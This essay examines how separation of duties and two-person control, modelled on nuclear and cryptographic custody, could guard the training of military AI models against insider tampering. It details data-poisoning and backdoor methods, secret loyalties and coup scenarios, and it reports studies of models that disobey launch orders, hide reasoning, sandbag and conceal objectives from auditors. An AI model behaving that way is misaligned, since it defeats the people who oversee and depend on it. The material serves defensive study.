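# Separation of duties and two-person control in the training of military AI models

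## What would a two-person rule for military AI models control?

A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive act alone. The United States applies versions of it to nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys, so that one corrupt, coerced or careless person cannot cause a disaster unnoticed. Separation of duties, a related practice familiar from banking and accountancy, divides a process among several people so that none controls every step. Armed forces developed these practices for objects they could lock up and count. They now also depend on AI models, whose behaviour results from a long training process, and many of the people who work on that training could change the result alone.

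Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work at the end of August 2026.

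A defence organisation faces all the risks that a tax office faces with such tools, and some worse ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an unlawful act by a military system can kill, and that international humanitarian law requires a force to review each new weapon for legality before using it. Such a review assumes that the weapon will stay the same, as a rifle does, but a model changes whenever somebody retrains it or edits its instructions. A two-person rule would therefore naturally control any change to a model's data, training, prompts or settings that could affect whose instructions it follows, what it refuses or what it treats as a target.

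### What training puts into a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine what it does. No programmer writes that behaviour line by line. This matters for security because tools can flag an altered line of code, while poisoned training data becomes part of the learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace, according to *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne's (2026) study of tampering with advanced models.

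Training usually happens in two rounds. A company first trains a base model, a general system, on an enormous body of text or images. Someone then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A few thousand example reports by analysts can teach a base model to write reports the same way.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations. Two models may be equally skilled at recognising a tank and still rank it differently as a target when it stands beside a hospital. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had twelve older language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, though they were able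 to understand the commands.

### The pipeline, step by step

The training pipeline is the series of steps that produces a model, from collecting data to installing the finished weights. Different people have access at each step, and the damage one of them could do also varies.

Collecting data for a base model is the step most open to outsiders, because much of the material comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne recount how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and how that text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. An outsider cannot control whether planted text survives the company's filters, however. A two-person rule can govern who admits a source to the training set and who alters the filters, but it cannot stop strangers from publishing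 text online.

Annotators then label part of the data, for instance by marking which vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher. One dishonest annotator can mislabel anything they handle, so the extent of the deception depends on their share of the data.

Engineers at the developing company choose the mix of data, write the training code and start the training run. At this stage a single change can carry over into every product later built on the base model, and the military customer is usually not involved.

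An insider has a better chance of tampering successfully with fine-tuning data. This data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering normally requires inside access, and an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less strictly than web data. Military secrecy may further reduce the number of people who see it. In March 2026, the Department of Defense was discussing plans to let companies train special versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance.

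Testers cannot change the weights, but they decide which behaviours their superiors learn about. A tester working alone can leave out an awkward scenario or record a failure as a pass, and the official who approves the release relies on those results. That official, acting alone, could also field a model that nobody had tested.

The last step is deployment, when an administrator copies the weights to the machines that will run them. A dishonest administrator could install different weights. The standard defence is a digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommend taking the fingerprint immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. This protects against a later swap but not against earlier tampering, because a model corrupted during training also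 has a valid fingerprint. The administrator may not even need to change the weights. Many models receive standing written instructions, called the system prompt, before each use. A person who can edit these could insert the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model to appear only under a particular condition.

### Dividing the work and doubling the eyes

An accounts office uses separation of duties when the clerk who enters invoices cannot also release the payments. The two employees who do these jobs need not look at any document together. Two shop workers use two-person control when they count the day's takings together and both sign for the total. Each sees everything the other does and knows enough arithmetic to object if the count is wrong.

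Davidson and colleagues suggest separating duties in model development, so that different teams write the document describing how a model should behave, write the code that turns such documents into training data, produce the data, and run the training. A person confined to one team would find it much harder to plant an elaborate hidden purpose, but might still be able to corrupt the model in a small way while working alone on that team's share. They therefore also want several people to review all the code that goes into a model, though they acknowledge that two reviewers could conspire.

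A second reviewer helps only if they can see what is wrong with the work, which is doubtful for a trained model. According to Help Net Security, weights and code don't show from the outside whether a model would follow a launch order it had been instructed to refuse. A second signature is therefore much less useful on a file of weights than on a bank deposit. A two-person rule is probably most useful earlier in the process, when people can still read the data and the code.

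Joint approval could also apply to orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* includes schemes in which several people must authorise an autonomous weapon's actions. These schemes limit the orders a commander can give a system, while control over training determines how the system responds to those orders. A force could have either safeguard without the other.

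### Soldiers who refuse, and copies that do not

Soldiers have always been an informal check on the person at the top because they can refuse orders. Several commanders did so during South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought judges that this probably prevented something worse. The people whose refusal matters may be few. Davidson and colleagues cite figures from the historical literature showing that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small forces won because others did not step in.

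Five hundred soldiers given an unlawful order can each judge it by their own conscience, but five hundred copies of one model share the same disposition. If training makes the model more obedient, it does so in every copy. Likewise, a model trained to reliably refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every vehicle that uses it. The few people who shape the training therefore have an influence that no drill sergeant has had.

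The fullest argument about where this could lead is in a paper by Davidson and colleagues, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. The paper argues that rulers today, including dictators, depend on other people to fight and administer, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace those people. If the systems were loyal to one person, that person could seize power without persuading anybody.

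The loyalty might be open. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials rush to buy robots to replace soldiers while a rival power threatens, and the head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders, even if no one planned a coup.

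A model might also be secretly loyal, meaning it has been trained to serve one person's or group's interests while hiding that it does so. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies doing this. An executive could have the company's internal systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successors, and the armed forces would eventually buy the result. Checks at the point of purchase would come too late, which is the strongest reason for starting a two-person rule at the beginning of the pipeline, inside the company.

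Much of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as the paper acknowledges. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne, writing in 2026, think that simple backdoors are already feasible and that current models cannot scheme on someone's behalf, though models may become able to in the near future.

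*Loyalty Capture* (2026) provides some mild evidence about open loyalty in existing systems. It tested eight models from eight companies as advisers on investment cuts. Models that reported to a chief executive recommended larger cuts when the executive's bonus was at stake, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the eight. The effect also appeared when the models worked under an external audit with explicit instructions to be objective, so loyalty to a boss cannot be the whole explanation. Five in eight is not an estimate for models in general, because the researchers chose the panel partly to include models they expected to respond.

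Some readers of a summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected that a human coup might be better than the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that a human takeover would prevent an AI one. Then anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10 per cent should prefer the human coup. Someone in the same thread disputed the last assumption. A coup leader would have to hand enormous power to AI systems with few people watching, which is when disloyal systems could most easily keep it. If the systems gave it back, they were probably trustworthy and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Doubts about the 10 per cent figure aside, the reply seems right to me. The dispute matters little for training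 controls, because a rule that stops insiders from tampering with a model guards against both outcomes.

The other objection is more serious. A commenter tentatively suggested that leaders might use the safeguards to install their allies as supervisors of AI companies. Two approvers who owe their jobs to the same leader would not be an independent check on each other.

Emil Michael, undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, complained in March 2026 about contracts under which a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the supplier's terms, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He feared that a company would have too much control over a model, while Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader would. Joint approval could address both fears, provided that a supplier's new restriction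 also needs a second signature. It would also slow adoption, which Forethought accepts is a real drawback for a country with foreign rivals.

### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it. For a military model the list runs from the most junior staff to the most senior:

- An engineer who edits data or runs training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior technical staff handle the data and weights directly, and that their actions attract less notice in the organisation than an executive's would.
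- An annotator, perhaps at an outside labelling firm, who sees only a sliver of the data.
- An officer who supplies examples from operations, sets the requirements or accepts the model into service.
- A company executive, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and lean on internal reviewers.
- A senior official, up to the head of state, who may have the authority to order a change and to appoint the people who check it.
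- A foreign recruit, who could hold any of these jobs.

Fear of prison deters some employees who might corrupt a model. But Banerjee and Aarne note that in cases that don't involve a foreign government, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To their knowledge, no court has tested whether the act applies to employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately hold.

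A two-person rule has to count only humans, even when AI agents write code and prepare data. An engineer with a dozen agents is still one person, and an executive who has replaced a research team with agents has removed the colleagues who might have objected.

### Three hundred examples

In a hypothetical case, a defence contractor adapts a commercial base model to help with target prioritisation. The model reads sensor reports and ranks the objects in them, and an officer decides what to strike. Its fine-tuning set holds 20,000 examples, each pairing a report with the ranking that experienced analysts consider correct. An engineer with ordinary permission to edit the set adds 300 more, about 1.5 per cent of the total. Each new example includes a vehicle with a certain painted marking among other vehicles and ranks it last.

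The 300 examples read the same whether the marking belongs to a medical service or an enemy plans to paint it on missile launchers. In the first case the engineer has repaired a fault that endangered ambulances, and in the second the engineer has hidden the launchers from every unit that uses the model.

A few hundred training examples can matter. Anthropic researchers, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents were used in initial training, so the finding does not transfer directly to 300 fine-tuning examples, whose effect would depend on the model and the rest of the set.

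Suppose the contractor already separates duties and everyone except the engineer is honest. A colleague starts the training run without reading the data. The tester uses a standard set of scenarios in which no vehicle carries the marking, and the scores look normal. The official approves the scores, and the administrator installs weights whose fingerprint matches. The engineer has changed the model alone, even though the other four people did their jobs properly. Two-person control would require an analyst to review the 300 examples before training began, and the analyst would have to know whose marking it was.

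## What do nuclear and cryptographic custody require of two people?

The US Air Force lets nobody work alone on a nuclear weapon. It has a rule about how much the second person must know, and it carefully chooses who may work in pairs. The US armed forces guard their most sensitive cryptographic keys in a similar way. Both practices are decades old and offer some guidance on which parts of AI training a second person could usefully watch.

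### The nuclear two-person concept

Until 2020 the Air Force kept its two-person concept in a short document of its own, Instruction 91-104. The last edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), has five conditions for membership of a two-person team. Each member must:

- hold a certification under the personnel reliability programme, which screens people for nuclear duties
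- know the surety requirements of the task ("surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons)
- be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly
- have completed training in nuclear surety
- have an assignment to that particular task.

In March 2020 the Air Force moved these rules into a longer document, Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). The instruction kept the five conditions and added that a commander must authorise each member and a supervisor must verify that they qualify. The Air Force amended it in April 2022. It still appears to be in force, because the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-116* (2024), a set of storage rules from that December, cites it.

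The Air Force's stated aim has become more modest. In 2013 it was to make sure that a lone individual could not perform a wrong act on a weapon. Since 2020 it has been to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer aim is probably more honest, since a second person in the room makes tampering difficult but not impossible.

The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (2017) applies the screening to people who work on nuclear command systems or with special nuclear material, as well as those who handle warheads. The Department of Defense also evaluates them continuously. A defence contractor could adopt this screening for its engineers with few changes, because it concerns people rather than weapons.

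The ability to detect a wrong act is harder to transfer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) already required it, and also required keeping the number of people in each operation to the minimum. An extra person who cannot follow the work gains access to it but cannot check it.

The U.S. Air Force supports the requirement with several smaller rules. People must score at least 80 per cent on a closed-book test of 20 or more questions before they do nuclear work, and they repeat the training every 15 months. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of somebody inside. A two-person team must escort any unqualified visitor, and the escorts must be able to recognise a wrong act by the visitor. Team members must step in at once to stop any wrong act and report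 it.

These teams work in no-lone zones, areas where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical part of one. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has an opportunity to tamper, even if they don't take it. The Air Force allows a team member to use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if the lavatory gives no access to anything critical.

When no team is present, locks take its place. One approved storage method requires either two padlocks on every entrance, with no individual able to open both, or a combination lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a remote post that is always staffed. Crews also use seals that show whether anyone has opened a part. Only a two-person team may apply a seal, and people who do not install the seals must store and account for the unused ones, which adds separation of duties to two-person control. During some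 maintenance at missile launch centres, the crew also checks the seal's serial number with somebody off site, much like comparing a model's fingerprint with a copy stored elsewhere.

The Air Force may keep a critical component under two-person control from the time it is made until it is destroyed. Crews may deviate from this rule in a real emergency, but not in a war exercise. A single-seat aircraft has no room for a second person, so the Air Force at least bars pilots with interim certification from flying one that carries nuclear weapons. The two-person concept does not limit the president, who alone can order the use of these weapons.

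### Keeping the knowledge away from the weapon

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for making US warheads, sorts sensitive information about them into "Sigma" categories. Sigma 14 covers ways someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority, including ways around its safeguards. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (Directive 3150.02, 2013) barred people with access to Sigma 14 information from any two-person team that could get close enough to a weapon to tamper with it or damage it. The ban began six months after the directive took effect that April.

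The U.S. Department of Defense replaced its 2013 directive in December 2024 but kept the ban in the new version, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). A senior official must tell the armed services who has received Sigma 14 access, and the 2013 directive required the services to record a limit on those people's assignments.

The ban likely exists because a partner detects a wrong act by comparing it with the approved procedure. Someone who knows a weapon's weak points might find a wrong act that looks like the procedure, and even an honest, attentive partner would miss it. The ban prevents anyone from both studying the weak points and handling the weapon, and it does not imply that people with Sigma 14 access are untrustworthy.

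A military AI project has knowledge of the same kind. Its testers know which phrases get past a model's refusals, and the engineers who maintain its data filters know what the filters miss. The engineer who added 300 examples about a painted marking would have been much less likely to be caught if they had known that no test scenario contained the marking. So a contractor could reasonably bar anyone from both seeing the test scenarios and editing the fine-tuning data.

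The separation could never be as complete as it is for warheads. A technician can follow a maintenance procedure without knowing how to defeat the weapon, but anyone competent to review a fine-tuning set has a fair idea of how to corrupt one. It makes more sense to restrict particular secrets, such as the test scenarios, the filter settings and any backdoor triggers testers have discovered, than to ban general expertise, which would leave no reviewers.

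### Two-person integrity and the Walker ring

A cryptographic key is a secret value that a machine uses to scramble and unscramble messages. An enemy who has the machine but not the key cannot read the messages. The US armed forces protect their most sensitive keys with two-person integrity, which the training text *Two-Person Integrity* describes as a measure to prevent access by a single person. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. Containers need two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. The equipment needs two locking devices and a physical barrier.

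The U.S. Air Force applies two-person integrity to every Top Secret key and to the equipment that generates such keys. A 1994 edition of its rules, *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, covers the keys through production, transport, storage and use. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020) still included a section on two-person integrity.

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, showed that a lone custodian can sell secrets for years without being caught. He looked after cryptographic material in Norfolk, Virginia, and sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, first from his own post and later through a ring he recruited. The ring included his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was also a Navy communications specialist. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) puts Walker's earnings at about $1 million. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*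 dates his sales of cryptographic material from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976. The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

The keys were especially valuable because the Soviets had another way to get the machines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy knew that North Korea's capture of the spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 had compromised the KW-7, the code machine that US forces used most widely. After that, the secrecy of the messages depended on the keys. An inventory can reveal a stolen warhead, but it won't reveal that a custodian copied a key and put the original back in the safe.

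Evidence that the Walker case led to stricter rules is thin. In a comment under a post by the security writer Schneier (2005), a reader signing as Boyd recalled that cryptographic materials required two-person control after the arrest. Boyd said most safes became a safe within a safe, with half the staff knowing the outer combination and the other half the inner one, and called the scheduling a nightmare. This is one person's memory, but the scheduling problem is plausible, and it would be harder for a small contractor team with few cleared staff than for a ship's crew.

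A second lock would also not have helped if Walker and Whitworth had held one combination each.

### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had a similar failure with its computer systems. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from them. Motherboard reported that the agency had no reliable list at the time of the people with privileged access, the kind that system administrators have and ordinary users don't need.

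The NSA responded with 40 security measures under the name "Secure-the-Net". One required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. Another introduced two-stage authentication for administrators, which normally means checking one person's identity twice rather than requiring a second person. In June 2015 the agency told the intelligence committees of Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

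Auditors for the Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven of the measures in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), and judged that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partially and three ineffectively. Two-person access was one of the two carried out partially. Staff followed consistent steps to authorise entry to the rooms, but at three of the four sites the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Two people could have entered a room together, as the rule required, and one could have opened a server while the other was looking elsewhere.

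The three ineffective measures concerned what administrators could do anywhere in the network. The NSA had not fully installed technology to monitor their activity, and it had not reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed the lack of a strategy with a way to measure whether each step was complete. The four sites were not a random sample, and the agency may have fixed these faults since 2016. The gap between physical and network controls is the important part of the finding for AI, because two people at the door of a data centre can't stop an administrator from changing a file over the network.

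The Department of Defense has begun to adapt its nuclear rules to this problem. One of its four nuclear surety standards, reworded in 2024, requires the services to prevent unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior department official, said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording takes effect only when the services revise their own rules, and it doesn't settle how two people should watch a digital act.

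### Five conditions, and where training meets them

The nuclear and cryptographic rules work best when five things are true:

- **Discrete act.** Someone opens a container or breaks a seal, and the partner knows when to start watching and when to stop.
- **Visible to both.** Neither person has to rely on the other's account of what happened.
- **Recognisably wrong in time.** Crews must perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, so a partner can spot a departure and halt it before any harm follows.
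- **Hard to copy.** Nobody can take a duplicate away and work on it unobserved. Keys fail this condition, but a force can replace a key, after which a stolen copy is useless for new messages.
- **A barrier one person cannot pass.** The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* has the same aim, that no lone individual should have unrestricted access. The NSA's unlocked racks fell short of it.

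The table applies these conditions to the training pipeline. Its entries are judgements about how such work is usually organised, not audit findings. Merging data or code means adding a proposed change to the main version that everybody uses.

| Step | Discrete act? | Visible to both? | Recognisably wrong in time? | Hard to copy? | Barrier one person cannot pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | No, thousands of small decisions | Rarely, as annotators work apart | Only if a second person labels the same item | No | Rarely |
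| Merging fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer opens the examples | Sometimes, given knowledge of the subject | No | Possible in software |
| Merging training code or filter settings | Yes | Yes | Often, though subtle faults can get through | No | Possible in software |
| Starting a training run | Yes | Yes, both can read the settings | Yes, against a list of approved data and settings | No | Possible in software |
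| The run itself | No, it may last days or weeks | No, both see only summary figures | Rarely | No, the system saves copies of the weights as it goes | Weak, if administrators can reach the machines |
| Testing | Partly, many scenarios and one report | Yes, if both see the raw results | Partly, against an agreed list of scenarios | No, and leaked scenarios lose their value | Possible for the final report |
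| Approving a release | Yes | Both see the report but not the disposition | Only as far as the tests reach | Not relevant | Yes, two signatures |
| Exporting or installing weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, a wrong fingerprint or destination shows at once | No, though the files are large | Possible, if no other route to the files exists |
| Editing the system prompt | Yes | Yes, the text is short | Often, though a trigger phrase can look harmless | No | Possible in software |

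No step meets all five conditions. Exporting or installing weights comes closest to a nuclear operation, because two people can agree in advance on the right file and the right machine and then check both, although they would not detect earlier tampering.

Everything in the pipeline is a file and can be copied. An engineer can take a set of weights home, as Walker could have taken a key, and alter the copy with nobody watching. To do harm within the force, the engineer must then get the altered copy back in, which the fingerprint check makes difficult. Theft is harder to remedy, because a navy can issue new keys but a stolen model keeps working for whoever has it.

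A reviewer of training data has more time than a nuclear technician's partner. The partner may have only seconds to stop a wrong movement, but a batch of data has no effect until somebody starts a training run, so the reviewer can take a week, consult a specialist or ask for the source of each example.

The reviewer has no written procedure to compare the batch against, because no manual lists the correct ranking for every vehicle in every setting. The reviewer therefore has to rely on competence where a weapons crew can rely on a checklist. The Air Force requires people to pass a test before they do nuclear work, and a contractor could likewise test its data reviewers on batches in which a colleague has deliberately hidden some corrupted examples. A reviewer who misses most of them should not serve as the second person.

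## Why can a second reviewer not easily see what training changed?

When a programmer changes a missile's guidance software, a second person can get a list of the lines that changed. They can read each line, ask the programmer why it is there, and run the program with and without it. Somebody who knows the programming language can recognize a line that makes the missile ignore a signal by reading it.

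After an engineer fine-tunes a model, a computer can easily list the differences between the old and new weights, but the list may have billions of entries because training adjusts the weights together in many small steps. One entry might show that a weight changed from 0.01382 to 0.01379. A reviewer cannot tell from that entry, or from a million like it, how the model now treats an ambulance.

Reviewers of model weights have a harder job than arms inspectors have had, because no instrument can read a file of weights the way a radiation detector reads a missile. Help Net Security describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, from the SS-25, which was legal and had the same first stage. They could do it with radiation detectors because the two missiles gave off different neutron signatures.

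A reviewer therefore has to work indirectly, by reading the training data, questioning the finished model, or using software to compare the model's inner workings before and after training. Researchers have tested all three methods on models that they or their colleagues had deliberately corrupted, so there is some evidence about how often each one works.

### How little bad data it takes

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran every combination three times.

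Planting a backdoor with 250 documents worked in models of every size tested, although those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the data, which would have protected large models because nobody could supply enough bad text.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests. This experiment is closer to the case of the contractor whose engineer slipped 300 examples about a painted marking into a set of 20,000.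 If the result carries over, the contractor could not counteract the 300 by adding more good examples.

All the planted behaviours were simple: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, or answering a request the model would normally refuse. Ranking any vehicle with a certain marking last is about as simple. Lasting loyalty to one person is much more complicated, and nobody can tell from these experiments how many examples it would take. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor in a base model would survive the safety training that companies normally do next.

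### What a very good filter lets through

Suppose a company's filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. One in a thousand gets through, so an attacker who needs 250 in the final training set must plant 250,000.

The poisoned documents would be a tiny share of a modern training set. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model with five trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens of text. They allow 1,150 tokens per document, so the 250,000 documents the attacker needs come to about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the total. The poisoned documents in the 72-model experiment were longer, averaging about 1,680 tokens, which raises the share to 0.00042 per cent. If the filter were ten times better, the attacker would have to plant 2.5 million documents, but even those would be less than 0.005 per cent of the text.

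The calculation generously assumes that the filter never discards clean text. A filter that wrongly removed one clean document in a thousand would discard about 100 billion tokens of harmless text along with the 287 million poisoned tokens. A second person who checked the discarded text would find roughly 350 times as much harmless text as poisoned text, and the 250 poisoned documents that got past the filter would not be in it. Reading the whole training set at an ordinary speed would take one person more than two million working years.

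An attacker could not hide 250,000 documents in the contractor's 20,000 fine-tuning examples, and a filter that caught 99.9 per cent of bad examples would probably remove all 300 of the engineer's. But that rate would not hold against an insider who had studied the filter. If the filter missed half of the bad examples, 500 would be enough to leave 250 in the set.

However, people can read a set this size. At two minutes an example, one person would need about four months to read all 20,000, and a day or two to read a batch of 300. A second person can therefore realistically review fine-tuning data, but for web text they can at most review the filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any change to a filter, and that the company regularly plant known bad samples to check that the filter still catches them.

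### Data that looks innocent

A second reviewer can read every training example and still miss what a model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats, although the lists it was trained on never mentioned them.

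The effect now looks more fragile than it did in 2025. Nief and colleagues could reproduce it in two families of open models but not in Llama 3.1. It appeared when they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model chose wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers, against 8.9 per cent before training, but the figure fell to about 13 per cent without the system prompt used in training.

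Those results cover small open models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Nief and colleagues could not investigate because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure. The effect can occur when a contractor uses a cheap add-on and a fixed system prompt, so I would not dismiss it yet.

Banerjee and Aarne note that subliminal learning works only if teacher and student come from the same base model. Reading the synthetic examples does not help a reviewer detect it, but if the contractor records which model wrote each one, the reviewer can question any that came from the same family as the model being trained.

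Some other attacks are harder to catch by reading the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which poisoned examples got past an AI judge even though the experimenters had told it exactly how the attack worked. They cite another in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared anywhere in the training data. They know of no technique that detects either attack, or subliminal learning. Reading the data would still have caught the painted marking, because the engineer had written it plainly into all 300 examples.

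### Questioning the finished model

Questioning a model can fail to reveal what training changed. The best-known demonstration is the "sleeper agents" experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* summarises. The researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Simple attempts to train the trigger away failed and led the models to hide their reasoning.

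In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game. They gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in its training's scoring system, and trained it not to reveal the objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only question the model.

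This evidence is limited to one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Still, the foundation points out that most outside auditors are in the same position as the team that failed. A defence ministry that rents a model through a company's interface is also in that position.

Access to the weights does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One group prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging). A second group had 160 person-hours to identify those two and could examine the models' internal activity but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all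 three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin.

The three false positives matter as much as the miss, because an official using these results to decide which models to release would have rejected three good ones and might have let a bad one through.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This kind of hidden behaviour may be easier to remove than to detect. A force could give every model it receives a short round of extra training on data it trusts, although a second person would have to review that change too. The game had only two sandbagging models and one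 team of auditors, and the researchers warn that sandbagging with other causes could be harder to remove.

Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and ran the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a defence ministry would fear.

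The agent made ten guesses in each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best of the extra tools raised this to 58.0 per cent. Average success across the tools varied with how the researchers had trained the models, from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Some tools produced false leads that distracted the agent from questions that would have worked.

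Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an officer with ten theories about a model, one of which may be right, still has to decide whether to field it. The auditor in these runs was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues think behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning, as theirs were, may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Models may also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

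### Comparing the model before and after

A more direct approach is model diffing, which uses software to describe how two versions of a model differ and is the nearest thing to a programmer's list of changed lines. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both versions on ordinary text and finds the words that the new version has become more likely to produce. It is based on the idea that training affects a model's output slightly everywhere, even on text unrelated to the behaviour in question.

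Other methods compare the weights or the activity inside the two models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several of these methods by having each produce ranked lists of words. If somebody has secretly trained a model to talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and created 12 test settings, half of them designed to evade certain methods. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

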